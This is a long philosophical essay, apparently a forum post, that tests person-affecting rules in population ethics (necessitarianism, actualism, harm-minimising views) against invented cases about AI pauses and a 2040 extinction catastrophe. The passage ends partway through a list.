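The biology is fairly secure. So is the claim that the roughly 100 million children who are in the womb at the time of the decision and will later be born are the same children under every option. Large policies also plausibly change the identity of everyone alive eventually. Parfit supposes that after two centuries, nobody alive under one energy policy would have been born under the other, and *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (Pummer 2024) stipulates the same period in a case about carbon emissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Parfit asking how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

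This doesn't settle what happens over five or ten years, the period that matters for Ben. The examples depend on an assumed period of two centuries, and we can't observe which births would differ if 2026 went another way. *How fragile was history?* suggests that none of us might exist if Genghis Khan's parents had waited until the following morning to conceive, but that effect would have had about eight centuries to spread.

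A rough calculation shows how much depends on the speed. Suppose the decision comes at the end of 2026 and the catastrophe at the end of 2040. At 130 million births a year, there are 1.82 billion interval births. If the share of new conceptions affected by the decision rises steadily from none to all over one year, only 165 million of these children (9%) would have been born under either option, most of them already in the womb when the decision is made. If the rise takes ten years, 750 million (41%) would have been born either way. Ben, conceived about four years after the decision, has no chance of counting on the first assumption and about a 60% chance on the second.

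For a pause reported worldwide, something like the one-year figure seems more plausible to me than the ten-year one, and the true period could be much shorter. A grant to one researcher would presumably take longer, but I can only guess how much longer. In either case, the rule excludes almost all interval births after some number of years. It still counts everyone alive at the decision, children already in the womb and some of those conceived soon afterwards. For a catastrophe several decades away, these are nearly the same people a presentist counts.

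Necessitarianism then faces the same objections as presentism. A necessitarian choosing between two AI policies in 2026 leaves Ben out because he exists under only one of them, but she must count him once he is born. She can therefore reverse her view of a safety measure, just as a presentist can. She is also indifferent between future bliss and hell, since nobody lives in both futures.

Singer himself doubts the prior existence view when he considers a choice between continuing to burn cheap fossil fuels and adopting a sustainable policy. Burning the fuel is slightly better for people now, their children and perhaps their grandchildren, while the sustainable policy is much better for many later centuries. But the choice changes who will live in those centuries, so it is hard to see what is wrong with burning the fuel if we accept the prior existence view. Singer concludes that the view "leaves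 out something vital" and that we should compare the lives people will have with the lives that others would have had in their place.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers reply that a particular person is no more likely to exist under the bad choice than under the good one. In 2026, Ben's chance of ever being conceived is tiny whether or not governments regulate AI, and nobody has any reason to think it is higher if they do nothing. Doing nothing may then be a worse prospect for him, because he would be more likely to die at nine if he did exist. This is a reasonable point about harm, but the necessitarian still wouldn't count Ben, because she counts only people who will exist under every option, and he almost certainly won't. If she required only an equal chance of existing under every option, she would have to consider an enormous number of possible children,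 nearly all of whom will never be born.

### Counting places instead of people

AI policy may change which children are born in 2031, but it need not change how many. A necessitarian could therefore count the places that somebody will fill. Heyd uses the philosopher R. I. Sikora's term "inevitable slot" for a child who is certain to be born but whose identity is not yet fixed. He separates the fact that future people will exist from the question of who they will be. Whoever they are, they will need clean air, food and water, and the present generation has to take those needs into account.

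Whatever governments decide about AI, about 130 million children, less some childhood deaths, will be nine years old in 2040, and a catastrophe would kill them, whoever they turn out to be. This approach therefore counts Ben's place among them, even if it does not count Ben himself. It does not count Chloe's place in 2045, because that place will exist only if the catastrophe is prevented.

But Heyd does not apply the idea everywhere. In one of his cases, a woman with rubella can conceive a deaf child now or a hearing child in three months. She will have one child either way, so one place seems inevitable, but Heyd replies that these are two particular potential individuals and that neither has any moral standing. In his view, only the interests of other people, such as the parents, can make it a duty to wait. He objects that comparing two potential people because they fit the same description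 leads to an impersonal view, but the description "child born in 2031" seems open to the same objection. He allows places in energy policy because people have biological needs whoever they are, but the child in the rubella case would also benefit from hearing, whoever it was.

Other philosophers apply the repair more consistently. Thornley distinguishes narrow views, which match a person in one outcome only with that same person in another, from wide views, which also match different people as counterparts. His example is a choice between creating Healthy, a person with a well-being of 100, and Unhealthy, a person with a well-being of 1. Narrow views permit either choice because neither person exists in both outcomes, but on wide views the two are counterparts, so it is wrong to create Unhealthy.

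The matching follows a counterpart relation. Christopher Meacham uses one in his theory that people should minimise harm, and Teruji Thomas uses similar relations. The relation first pairs everyone who exists in both outcomes with themselves. It then pairs the remaining people across the two outcomes until one outcome has nobody left to pair. Thornley calls a relation that makes as many pairs as possible "saturating". Suppose Ben is born in 2031 if AI companies carry on as they are and dies at nine, while a pause would lead his parents to have Beth instead, who lives to 80. If Ben and Beth are counterparts, a wide necessitarian counts the 71-year difference between their lifespans, while a narrow necessitarian does not.

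This restores the interval births but partly gives up the person-affecting idea that one outcome can be better than another only by being better for someone. The pause is not better for Ben, who would then never exist, and if existing cannot be better for someone than not existing, it is not better for Beth either. Thornley therefore finds wide views hard to reconcile with that idea. A wide necessitarian can still exclude Chloe, because she has no counterpart in the world where everyone dies in 2040. But a necessitarian who has accepted a gain that goes to nobody in particular needs a new reason for excluding her.

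It also matters who is paired with whom. A saturating relation requires only as many pairs as possible, so it could pair Ben with Chloe instead of Beth. If people born later would live much longer, that pairing could greatly increase the loss. *Repugnance and replacement*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a formula that doesn't use individual pairs. It first adds up the well-being of the necessary people under each option. It then takes the average well-being of the contingent people under that option and multiplies it by the smallest number of contingent people under any option.

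Suppose all 1.8 billion interval births are contingent. If the catastrophe happens, these people live for seven years on average. If it doesn't, they live to 80 and nobody is born after them. The formula counts a loss of 73 years for each of 1.8 billion places, or about 131 billion life-years, as a near-termist would expect. Now suppose that survival also leads to 98.2 billion later people who live for 500 years each. Chloe and her successors add no places to the count, but they raise the average life without the catastrophe to about 492 years. The loss grows to roughly 873 billion life-years, more than six times as much. A near-termist therefore can't use this formula to exclude the far future.

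The same post describes a more alarming problem for the wide view. In one possible future, 8 billion living humans and 1 trillion future humans all have a well-being of 1,000. In another, the living humans die early with a well-being of 10, and 11 trillion artificial minds take humanity's place, each with a well-being of 10,000. A wide necessitarian who adds up gains and losses pairs the trillion future humans with a trillion of the artificial minds. Each pair yields a gain of 9,000, and together these gains are more than 1,000 times the loss to the living humans who are killed. She should therefore prefer the replacement, unless she gives special weight to humanity or to the worse off. A narrow necessitarian rejects it because she counts only the 8 billion, but for the same reason she leaves Ben out.

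### What happens when someone adds an option

Because the rule counts only people who exist under every option, adding an option can remove people from the count. Greaves illustrates the problem with three outcomes, A, B and C. Person x exists in all three, and person y exists only in A and B. Suppose x is slightly better off in A and y is much better off in B. If A and B are the only options, both people count and B is better. Once C is available, y no longer exists under every option, so only x counts and A becomes better than B, even though neither A nor B has changed.

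The same thing can happen with AI policy. Suppose a government is choosing between light and thorough testing of a new system. To isolate the problem, assume the same children would be born under both policies. Light testing brings some medical benefits that mostly help older people, but adds a risk that falls more heavily on the young, who have more years to lose. The government then considers a third option, never building the system, under which different children would be born. The figures below are invented and are in billions of life-years relative to thorough testing.

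| Option | People alive now | Children born under both testing policies |
|---|---|---|
| Light testing | +10 | −30 |
| Thorough testing | 0 | 0 |
| Never build it | −5 | Do not exist |

When the only options are light and thorough testing, a necessitarian counts everyone in the table and chooses thorough testing, because light testing loses 20 billion life-years overall. If "never build it" is added as an option, whether the children exist depends on the choice, so she counts only people alive now and chooses light testing. Adding the most cautious policy, which she never wanted to choose, therefore moves her from thorough testing to light testing, the least cautious policy.

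She could avoid this by saying that a ban is not a real option, but then the number of deaths she counts depends on what she regards as politically possible. A private donor who cannot ban anything might count children whom a government has to ignore. Most governments also have some option that would lead to different children being born, even if they would never take it. If she includes all such options, Ben no longer counts, even in a choice between two policies that would both have led to his birth.

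Some philosophers, including Meacham, think this kind of dependence on the available options may be a virtue, and in some cases it seems right. Pummer describes a person who can save two strangers, Albert and Betty, only at great cost to himself. He may refuse to make the sacrifice. If he can save only Albert, he may do that too. But if he can save both for the same sacrifice, it is wrong to save Albert alone, because the option of saving both gives Betty a complaint she did not have before. In the testing example, the possibility of a ban gives nobody a new complaint against thorough testing. It also does nothing to answer the children's complaint against light testing, yet the necessitarian stops counting that complaint once a ban is possible.

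*Repugnance and replacement* discusses a repair based on the work of the economist Partha Dasgupta. In its narrow form, one first rules out any option that is worse than another containing exactly the same people, then chooses the remaining option that is best for the necessary people. This works in the testing example. Light testing fails the first step because it is worse than thorough testing for the same population, and thorough testing is better than the ban for people alive now.

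But if one policy leads to even one extra birth, the first step rules out nothing and light testing comes out best again. A broader version that compares options with equal numbers of people has the same weakness. The post suggests instead ruling out any option that is worse than another according to several theories, for example because both its total and its average well-being are lower. This would work for populations of different sizes. However, if people born after 2040 would have good lives, an option that leads to extinction could be ruled out at the first step largely because Chloe and her successors are missing from it, even though necessitarianism was supposed to leave them out.

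## Actualism: counting everyone who actually exists

Adding a ban on AI to the list of options can force a necessitarian to stop counting Ben. An actualist still counts him if he is ever born, whatever else the government could have done and whichever other children his parents might have had.

The philosopher W. V. Quine thought people should respect the interests of those now unborn, but only of those who will actually exist. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, connects this view with Quine's general refusal to recognise unactualised possibilities. If there are no merely possible people, nobody loses out when humanity ends before Chloe is born, which is a reason not to count her. Greaves thinks actualism is perhaps the most popular of the three rules.

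In *Axiological actualism*, Parsons (2002) presents actualism as a theory of value, on which the better of two states of affairs is the one that is better for the people who actually exist. In Gustafsson's version, we add up, for each outcome, the well-being of everyone who actually exists and also exists in that outcome, and the outcome with the larger sum is better. The two versions can treat Chloe differently.

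Actual people include everyone who exists at any time, so someone born in 2131 is as actual as Ana. But who is born in 2131 depends partly on what people do now, including whether they prevent the catastrophe.

### Where actualism and the headcount part

We assume for now that the same Ben is born whatever anyone decides. If the catastrophe kills everyone in 2040, the actual people include Ana and Ben, but not those who would have been born later. An actualist compares the lives of actual people with the longer lives they would otherwise have had, and gets the same toll as someone who counts everyone alive in 2040. She also counts people who die of other causes in 2035, but they don't add to the toll because the catastrophe doesn't shorten their lives.

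Presentism and actualism differ when a catastrophe leaves survivors who go on having children. Suppose a girl is born in 2045 into a ruined country. A presentist who counts only the people alive in 2040 leaves her out, while an actualist includes her. If she would have been born even without the catastrophe, the actualist counts her hardship as part of the damage.

The difference is much larger if people avoid the catastrophe. The headcount stays the same, since Ana and Ben are still the ones who would have died. But Chloe is now an actual person, and so is everyone born after her. In one of Thornley's scenarios, Earth supports 10 billion people per century for a billion years, or 100 quadrillion in all. If an actualist in that future looks back on a successful safety policy, they have to ask whether it was better for all those people too.

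### Can existing be better for someone?

The philosopher John Broome argues that living cannot be better for a person than never having existed. If it were better for Chloe to live, then never existing would have been worse for her. But if she had never existed, there would have been no Chloe for it to be worse for.

In class notes on the question, Greaves divides this argument into two premises: that a comparison can be true of Chloe only if she exists, and that if the comparison is true, it must be true in both of the worlds compared. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz reject the second premise. On their view, if Chloe exists, survival was better for her, but if she had never existed, this would not have been true and nobody would have been worse off.

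In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Spencer defends the same position by comparing what is good for people with what they prefer. A miserable person can prefer a world in which she never exists, although she would have no preferences there. In the same way, one world could be better for her than another even if she exists in only one of them.

Other philosophers reject the first premise. Melinda Roberts assigns a person a well-being level of zero in any world where she does not exist. Krister Bykvist objects that "well-being presupposes being". Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve avoid this objection by holding that a world without Chloe can be worse for her even though she has no level of well-being in it.

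*Introduction*, an online essay on utilitarianism and interests, takes the middle position that causing people to exist can be good or bad for them, but not better or worse. Greaves doubts that this helps, because calling something good may just mean it is better than some implied alternative.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz seem to have the best reply for an actualist. Their reply does not require Chloe to have any properties in a world without her, and actualists already judge outcomes from the standpoint of one world. But a near-termist who accepts it must again count the vast number of future people she had set aside. If people prevent a catastrophe that would have killed 8 billion, the beneficiaries include those 8 billion and 100 quadrillion others, about 12.5 million times as many.

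| What happens in 2040 | Headcount at the date | Actualism, if existing can be better for someone | Actualism, if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Ana and Ben lose | Ana and Ben lose | Ana and Ben lose |
| People avoid the catastrophe | Ana and Ben gain | Ana, Ben, Chloe and everyone after her gain | Ana and Ben gain |

A near-termist who wants the results in the last column has to side with Broome, but his reasoning also implies that existing can never be worse for someone than not existing, even if her life is nothing but suffering. Part of the appeal of Parsons's principle is that a possible person's well-being can be a reason against creating her but never a reason for it. If a miserable life is not worse for the person who lives it than never existing, it is hard to see why her well-being would be a reason against creating her.

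The last column also depends on Parsons's wording. On Gustafsson's version, we only add up well-being. Chloe contributes 80 good years to the world where she lives and nothing to the world where she doesn't, so she counts in full even if Broome is right. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, suggest switching to sums for this reason, since nobody disputes that the world with Chloe contains more of her well-being.

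### Strong and weak actualism

The calculation so far assumes that the outcome is already settled. To say what people ought to do, an actualist also has to judge options that people do not take. In *Voices from another world*, a critique of actualism, Hare (2007) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A strong actualist judges every option by its effects on the people of the actual world, while a weak actualist judges each option by its effects on the people who would exist if someone took it.

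Spencer compares the two versions using a pair of simple cases. In the first, we can create Joy, who would be happy, or nobody. In the second, we can create Misery, who would be miserable, or nobody. Neither choice affects anyone else. Spencer assumes that existing can be better or worse for someone, and he wants to explain why it seems permissible not to create Joy but obligatory not to create Misery, a contrast philosophers call the procreation asymmetry.

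On strong actualism, if we don't create Joy, no actual person is worse off, so we have done nothing wrong. If we do create her, she is actual and glad to exist, so creating her was obligatory. This obligation exists only when people have fulfilled it, so nobody ever breaks it. The case of Misery is a bigger problem for the view. If we create her, we act wrongly, as we should expect. But if we don't, she isn't actual, and a strong actualist has to say that creating her would have been permissible.

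A weak actualist avoids this result by judging each option by its effect on the people who would exist if it were taken. Creating Misery is bad for Misery, so it is wrong whether or not anyone does it. Creating nobody is always permissible, because none of the people who would exist without Joy loses anything.

Another of Thornley's scenarios shows most clearly how the versions differ on existential risk. A disaster will end humanity a century from now, soon after the present generation has lived out its life. People today can raise the chance that the 100 quadrillion will exist by making their own lives barely worth living. Suppose this sacrifice is certain to work. If people make it, the 100 quadrillion are actual, and a strong actualist who adds up well-being concludes that the sacrifice was obligatory. If people carry on as before, the 100 quadrillion never exist, and she concludes that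 the sacrifice would have been wrong. Thornley notes that strong actualism might have this consequence in a similar case. A weak actualist permits both choices.

Weak actualism therefore looks promising for a near-termist. In the 2040 case, a weak actualist judges doing nothing by its effects on Ana and Ben, who die early. Doing nothing is wrong if prevention would leave them better off overall. If prevention would leave them worse off, doing nothing is permissible, however many people like Chloe never exist as a result. Chloe's interests can make prevention permissible even then, but they cannot make it a duty when there are only two options.

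They can when there are three options. Campbell and Kaczmarek describe Wilma, whose genetic disease would make any child of hers miserable unless she first takes a costly cure. The figures below follow from their calculation.

| Option | Wilma's well-being | Her child Pebbles's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 10 | Does not exist |
| Have Pebbles without the cure | 12 | −1 |
| Take the cure, then have Pebbles | 2 | 10 |

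Staying childless is wrong when judged by its effect on Wilma alone, because she would be better off having Pebbles without the cure. Having Pebbles without the cure is also wrong, because their combined total would be 12 with the cure and only 11 without it. The only permissible option is to have Pebbles with the cure, although this leaves Wilma much worse off than staying childless would. Strong actualists face the same problem, because their view also implies that she acts wrongly unless she takes the cure. Campbell and Kaczmarek call this problem the Parent Trap.

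A whole generation could be in Wilma's position. Suppose it could die out peacefully, it could live well but leave its descendants a wretched world, or it could live badly but leave them a good one. If the numbers are similar to those in Wilma's case, weak actualism implies that the generation has a duty to live badly, merely because it could have done better for itself by treating its descendants worse. Adding a bad option therefore brings back the duty to create a large future, which weak actualism seemed to avoid.

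The weak version faces two further objections. According to Gustafsson, Hare showed that it violates some compelling principles of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Campbell and Kaczmarek object that it isn't really actualism, since whether an act is permissible no longer depends on which world is actual. Their objection is mostly about the label, but people who adopt the weak version can no longer defend it by insisting that only actual people matter, because they condemn creating Misery even in a world where Misery never exists.

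### Future bliss or mediocrity

Greaves argues against actualism by changing her example of future bliss or hell. As before, nobody lives in both futures, but the lives in the worse one are now mediocre, meaning worth living but much less good than the blissful ones. If the blissful future is actual, only the people in it count, and an actualist correctly judges it better. If the mediocre future is actual, only its people count. Their lives are worth living and they would not exist in the blissful future, so the actualist judges the mediocre future better.

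Greaves uses mediocre lives here because hellish ones are not a problem for an actualist. If the hellish future were actual, the people in it would have been better off never existing, so the actualist would prefer the blissful future whichever of the two came about.

Without the assumption that Ben is born either way, the choice is again between letting AI companies carry on, so that Ben dies at nine, and imposing a pause, so that his parents have Beth instead and she lives to 80. If the companies carry on, Ben is actual and Beth isn't. He has nine happy years under that policy and none under the pause, so on Gustafsson's version his life counts in favour of the policy that kills him. If governments choose the pause, only Beth counts, and her 80 years favour the pause.

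An actualist who accepts Broome's argument does no better, because neither child's life then counts for or against either policy. Carrying on is not better for Ben than never existing, and the same is true of the pause for Beth.

This revises the earlier verdict that Ben "counts" under actualism. He does count, but his early death is a reason against the actual policy only when we compare that policy with alternatives in which he would have lived longer. Building a shelter in 2035 is such an alternative if it would have saved him, but pausing in 2026 is not, because he would never have been born. An actualist may therefore miss most of the loss that a headcount includes when a decision comes early enough to change most conceptions, even if the catastrophe happens and everyone in the headcount is an actual person.

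Hare's own response is to count people by the role they fill. On his website, he writes that sometimes what matters is the fate of whoever "would have been in your position", who may be someone who never exists. In 2040, somebody will be the nine-year-old child of Ben's parents, and it is better for that child, whoever it is, to reach 80. This restores the loss for the same reason that counting places instead of people did. But it compares Ben with Beth, who is merely possible in the world where Ben dies, so an actualist can't adopt it without giving up the claim that only actual people matter.

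### Should a choice's merit depend on whether we make it?

Broome calls it "quite implausible" that what people ought to do depends on what they actually do. Greaves describes the corresponding requirement for value, that the ranking of two outcomes should not depend on which of them is actual.

Spencer replies that some dependence of this kind is harmless. In one of his examples, a person is choosing which of two children to adopt, A or B, and B would gain slightly more from being adopted. If parents may favour their own child over a stranger's, adopting A is permissible once she has adopted him, because he is then her child. In another example, a person is choosing whether to move to a town or a city. If she moves to the city, she will come to prefer it, but if she moves to the town, she will be indifferent between them, so moving to the town is sensible only if she does it.

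In these examples, the permission remains when someone acts on it. Spencer thinks permissions that disappear as soon as someone uses them, like the supposed permission to create Misery, are different. He draws a parallel with belief. Someone's record may suggest that he would be a good politician, while his believing it would be strong evidence that he wouldn't. The evidence does not permit him to believe it, because it would no longer support the belief once he held it.

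Disappearing permissions can make wrongdoing certain. In Greaves's example, we can give person x a well-being of 11 instead of 10, but only by creating another person, y, with a well-being of −100. If we refuse, y never exists, so only x counts and we should have accepted. If we accept, y counts as well, and we should have refused. Either way, the right option was the one we didn't take, which Hare calls being "weakly fated to do what you ought not to do".

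Spencer's amended view, stable actualism, rules this out. Where possible, it permits an option only if it is best for the actual people and would also be best for the people who would exist if we chose it. This allows us not to create Joy and forbids us to create Misery. For cases where no option passes both tests, Spencer offers two extensions of the view: condemn every option, or permit the one that falls least short of the best result for the people who would exist if we chose it.

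This improves on strong actualism, but it does not answer Greaves's case. If we must create either Joy or Lesserjoy, whose life would be happy but less happy than Joy's, Spencer concludes that we ought to create whichever one we do create. He argues that, in hindsight, someone who has created Lesserjoy should be glad of it and should not wish she had created Joy instead.

That is much less convincing as a verdict on AI policy, though it may be true of a parent who loves a particular child. Ben's parents can be glad that they had Ben without thinking that the policy under which he died at nine was as good as a pause under which their child would have reached 80. Stable actualism also faces the Parent Trap. Campbell and Kaczmarek show that on both of Spencer's extensions, Wilma acts wrongly if she stays childless. They then construct two extensions that let her stay childless, but both can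 permit creating a person with a hellish life for a slight benefit to oneself.

*Modal Ethics* (2018) draws a more general conclusion from a case called Addition Plus. Person A can exist alone with a well-being of 10, or A and B can both exist, with either 11 for A and 1 for B or 5 each. If A exists alone, only A is actual, and an actualist must say that A should have had 11. But that option would treat B badly, since B could have had 5, and this is the reason not to choose it. According to *Modal Ethics*, this shows that merely possible people matter and refutes both versions of actualism. Spencer replies that the example depends partly on the value of equality, which he sets aside. Indeed, anyone who simply added up well-being would prefer 11 and 1 to 5 and 5. Wilma's case does not depend on equality in this way, so it is the more serious difficulty for actualism.

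### When one choice leads to another

AI policy is usually a series of decisions, and Gustafsson shows that a strong actualist can go wrong over a series even if she makes each decision correctly by her own standard. In his example, if you stop now, only Alice exists, with a well-being of 2. If you continue, you then choose between creating Bob, which leaves Alice with 1 and Bob with 7, and creating nobody, which leaves Alice with 3.

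You know that if you continued, you would create Bob. He would then be actual, and the total of 8 would exceed 3. But you stop, so only Alice is actual at the first choice. Continuing would give her 1 and stopping gives her 2, so actualism requires you to stop. Alice ends up alone with 2, although another pair of choices would have left her alone with 3.

An obvious reply is that you should continue and then not create Bob. Gustafsson considers a version of actualism on which you choose according to the best plan you could follow, even if you know you will not stick to it. This solves the problem in the example above, but he describes other cases where it fails in similar ways. The problem resembles the presentist's reversal over the two shelters, except that the group of people who count changes because of a prediction about what you will do, not because time has passed.

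### Deciding before anyone knows who is actual

In 2026, a decision-maker does not know whether Chloe will exist, partly because the future is uncertain and partly because Chloe's existence depends on what the decision-maker chooses. Bykvist raises the problem that if people have to know what they will do before they can work out what they ought to do, there is no point in deliberating.

One answer in Greaves's notes is that actualism could be a standard for judging actions without being a method for choosing them. That is coherent, but a government assessing a safety measure needs a method. Spencer's answer is that deliberation only has to rule out options that would be wrong if chosen. If several options remain, the agent can pick any of them, as someone must when faced with two identical bales of hay.

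Campbell and Kaczmarek describe another method, from Daniel Cohen, who defends strong actualism. Cohen treats wrongness as a matter of degree and says the decision-maker should take the option she expects to be least wrong, given who would be actual if she took it. In Greaves's example, accepting 11 for x would be very wrong, because y would then exist in misery. Refusing would be only slightly wrong, because x would lose a single unit, so she should refuse. Campbell and Kaczmarek accept that this method may give useful guidance, but they are still troubled that she would know she was acting wrongly as she followed it.

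The safety measure from the earlier example lowers the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%, so it prevents extinction in one case out of 100. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, we can assume that the measure does not change who is born before 2040, and that Chloe and her successors can benefit from existing.

- **If she adopts the measure,** the people who are actual in that one case include 100 quadrillion later people. Averaging over all the cases, the measure saves 80 million lives and adds a quadrillion more.
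- **If she rejects it,** humanity dies out in that one case and the later people never exist. Rejecting the measure costs 80 million lives in expectation and nothing more.

The same measure is therefore worth 80 million lives if she rejects it and over a quadrillion if she adopts it. If she averages the two figures, weighting them by how likely she is to adopt the measure, the larger figure dominates almost regardless of her estimate. Even a one-in-a-million chance of adopting it contributes a billion lives. The average is also probably meaningless, since it mixes the standpoints of two different populations.

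Under Cohen's method, she keeps the two figures separate. If the measure's burden on present people is equivalent to fewer than 80 million deaths, rejecting it would be wrong and adopting it would not, so she should adopt it. If the burden is greater than that but equivalent to fewer than a quadrillion, neither choice would be wrong when we count the people who would exist if she made it. The near-termist figure therefore determines when she must adopt the measure, and the vast future only widens the range of cases in which she may. This is probably the best an actualist can offer a near-termist, although it relies on there being only two options and on the same Ben being born under both.

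It would be simpler to forecast a single population and use it to judge every option. With a 5% risk of extinction, humanity will most likely survive, so the forecast includes Chloe and the 100 quadrillion. If extinction then prevents them from being born, all of them count as losing their lives. Each percentage point of risk therefore adds a quadrillion lost lives in expectation.

If the risk is instead 60%, the most likely future ends in 2040, the forecast includes only people like Ana and Ben, and each percentage point of risk equals 80 million expected deaths. On this method, the value of safety work therefore falls by a factor of more than 12 million when the risk passes 50% and extinction becomes the more likely outcome.

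A near-termist can avoid the jump by counting only the people who will be alive in 2040. Demographers can estimate that number without predicting whether humanity survives afterwards. But the estimate leaves out everyone born later, and actualism gives someone who expects humanity to survive no reason to exclude them.

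## Rules that count harm to future people but not the failure to create them

Many near-termists seem to hold a more conditional view than actualism. On this view, Ben's early death matters if he will exist, but nothing is lost if Chloe never exists, however happy she would have been.

The usual defence of this position appeals to complaints. Pummer imagines a button that would create Eve, who would have 60 happy years and no suffering, at no cost to anyone else. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists and so cannot complain, whereas Ben, who is alive in 2040, has good grounds for complaint. This suggests a rule that assesses each option by how much worse off the people in it are than they could have been, instead of using a single list of people who count.

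### Adding up shortfalls

Greaves lists Melinda Roberts, Christopher Meacham, Larry Temkin and Jacob Ross as philosophers who discuss theories of this kind. Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, begins with a simple version. For each person x who exists under option A:

harm to x under A = (highest well-being x has under any available option) − (x's well-being under A)

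We add up the harm to everyone who exists under A, and A is permissible if no other option does less harm in total. To find x's highest well-being across the options, Meacham counts her well-being as 0 in any option where she doesn't exist. So creating a miserable person with a well-being of −5 does 5 units of harm if we could have created nobody. Creating a happy person does no harm. Failing to create her does none either, because an option's total includes only harm to people who exist under it.

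"Harm" here includes losses that people merely fail to prevent. Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, gives the example of a bystander who lets a child drown. Some philosophers would deny that the bystander harms the child, but these theories count the harm of death that the child suffers.

Suppose that well-being is simply years lived, and that a safety measure would prevent the 2040 catastrophe without changing who is born before then.

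| Option | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 54 | 9 | Does not exist | 26 + 71 = 97 |
| Adopt the measure | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

This is exactly what the near-termist wanted. Ben's 71 lost years count in full, and Chloe makes no difference to either total.

Now suppose that the safer option is a pause, which leads Ben's parents to have Beth instead.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Beth | Total harm |
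|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 54 | 9 | Does not exist | 26 |
| Pause | 80 | Does not exist | 80 | 0 |

Ben could now have lived nine years at most, so his death counts as no harm. The pause still does less harm than carrying on, but only because of Ana. If she had an illness that would kill her before 2040 either way, she might die at 53 if the companies carry on and at 52 if a pause delays her treatment. The pause would then do one year of harm and carrying on would do none, so the pause would be wrong under the simple theory.

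Greaves considers this the most serious problem for the simple theory. Meacham responds by treating Ben and Beth as counterparts, which restores the 71 years. Temkin and Ross make harm only one part of morality and leave such cases to another part. Greaves asks what the harm part then adds, since the combined theory may no longer be neutral about creating happy people.

### When survivors could have been better off

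A different problem arises when there are more than two options. In one of Meacham's examples, we can either create nobody or create one person with a well-being of 5, and both are permissible. If we could also create her with a well-being of 10, creating her at 5 does 5 units of harm and becomes wrong, while creating nobody is still permissible. Ross calls this the problem of improvable life avoidance, because the theory gives us a reason to avoid creating a good life if it could have been better.

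Campbell shows how bad this can get with a version of one of Ross's cases.

| Option | Anne | Bob | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Does not exist | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

Minimising harm requires option 1, even though option 2 is better for Anne and would give Bob a good life. Bob's only complaint about option 2 would be that he could have had 1,000. Option 1 avoids that complaint by ensuring that he never exists, which doesn't benefit him.

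These rules can favour human extinction, because people who never exist have no complaints. Suppose humanity can survive under either of two policies. Under the first, Chloe will live to 80 and her neighbour Dan to 60. Under the second, Chloe will live to 60 and Dan to 80. Either policy harms one of them by 20 years of life. If humanity goes extinct before they are born, neither is harmed, so extinction is the only permissible option if we ignore everyone else.

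The deaths of present people count against extinction, but harm to later people may outweigh them. Lewis's total of 247 billion lost life-years comes to about 78 seconds for each of the 100 quadrillion later people in Thornley's long future. If every policy that lets humanity survive would leave later people short of the best lives they could have had, by more than 78 seconds of life each on average, then extinction does the least harm.

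Strict identity mostly avoids this result, since nearly all later people would exist under only one policy and so would have no shortfall. But then Ben's death doesn't count either. Using counterparts to count Ben requires also comparing each later person with counterparts under other policies, and 78 seconds is a very small shortfall.

Meacham discusses a related objection from Richard Sikora and Nils Holtug. If humanity continues, some future people will be miserable. Their misery counts against continuing and other people's happiness doesn't count in favour, so it seems we should stop having children. Meacham gives three replies:

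- Our intuitions about extinction also reflect people's wish to have children and the value of the species, neither of which bears on the asymmetry.
- A couple who decide not to have a child change the future just as much as a couple who have one, and there is no reason to expect less harm from their decision.
- If we measure harm by each person's expected well-being, a small chance of a miserable life need not make it wrong to create someone.

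The reply about couples works only while other people keep having children, so it does not help with extinction. The reply about expected well-being is better, but it deals only with the risk of misery, and a child whose prospects are good but could have been better still has a shortfall.

Michael McDermott and Joe Horton have developed more careful theories, on which an option is wrong only if someone can reasonably object to it. For McDermott, a person can reasonably object only if some alternative is better for her and does less total harm. In Ross's case, Bob can't reasonably object to option 2, because the only option he would prefer does more total harm. Horton's more complicated conditions make option 2 the only permissible choice.

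Campbell gives a counterexample to both theories. We can create Ella alone with a well-being of −9, create Ella and Fred with 1 each, or create Ella with −10 and Fred with 1,000. Giving them 1 each harms Fred by 999, since he could have had 1,000, while creating Ella alone harms her by only 10, since she could have had 1. On McDermott's theory Ella can't reasonably object to being created alone, so we may create one miserable person when we could have created two happy ones. Horton's theory also permits this.

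Campbell then proves that the problem is general. Any theory that permits every harmless option implies at least one of the following: we must sometimes avoid good lives in an even less plausible way, we may sometimes create only miserable people instead of only happy ones, we may sometimes allow unlimited harm, or we sometimes have no permissible option at all. The proof does not use cases like Ben and Beth, so appealing to counterparts does not avoid the problem.

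I'm not confident that near-termists can ignore such cases in practice. The cases depend on an option that benefits one person enormously at another's expense, and AI policy may include such options. If AI could eventually extend lives by centuries, a reckless policy might be very good for some later people and terrible for people now.

### Can a missing life be neutral?

Harm theories are mainly about which options are permissible. A near-termist might prefer a simpler claim about value, that a world with Chloe is just as good as the same world without her. John Broome argues against this claim.

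Suppose that Chloe could have a well-being of 5 or 100, and that her existence affects nobody else. If adding her is exactly as good as not adding her in both cases, the two worlds with Chloe must be equally good. But they contain the same people, and the world where she has 100 is better for her and worse for nobody. So adding her can be exactly as good as not adding her at one level of well-being at most, which might be 0 or something higher, and this can't be true of happy lives in general.

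Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, considers a weaker claim, that the world with Chloe is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without her. Some choices do seem to be like this. Jean-Paul Sartre's student had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French, and perhaps neither option was better, even though they weren't exactly equal in value. The weaker claim blocks the argument above, because two worlds can both be neither better nor worse than a third while one of them is better than the other.

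But neutrality of this kind is what Broome calls "greedy", because it can cancel out real harms and benefits. His example can be adapted to extinction by comparing three worlds:

- **Extinction:** everyone dies in 2040, and nobody is born afterwards.
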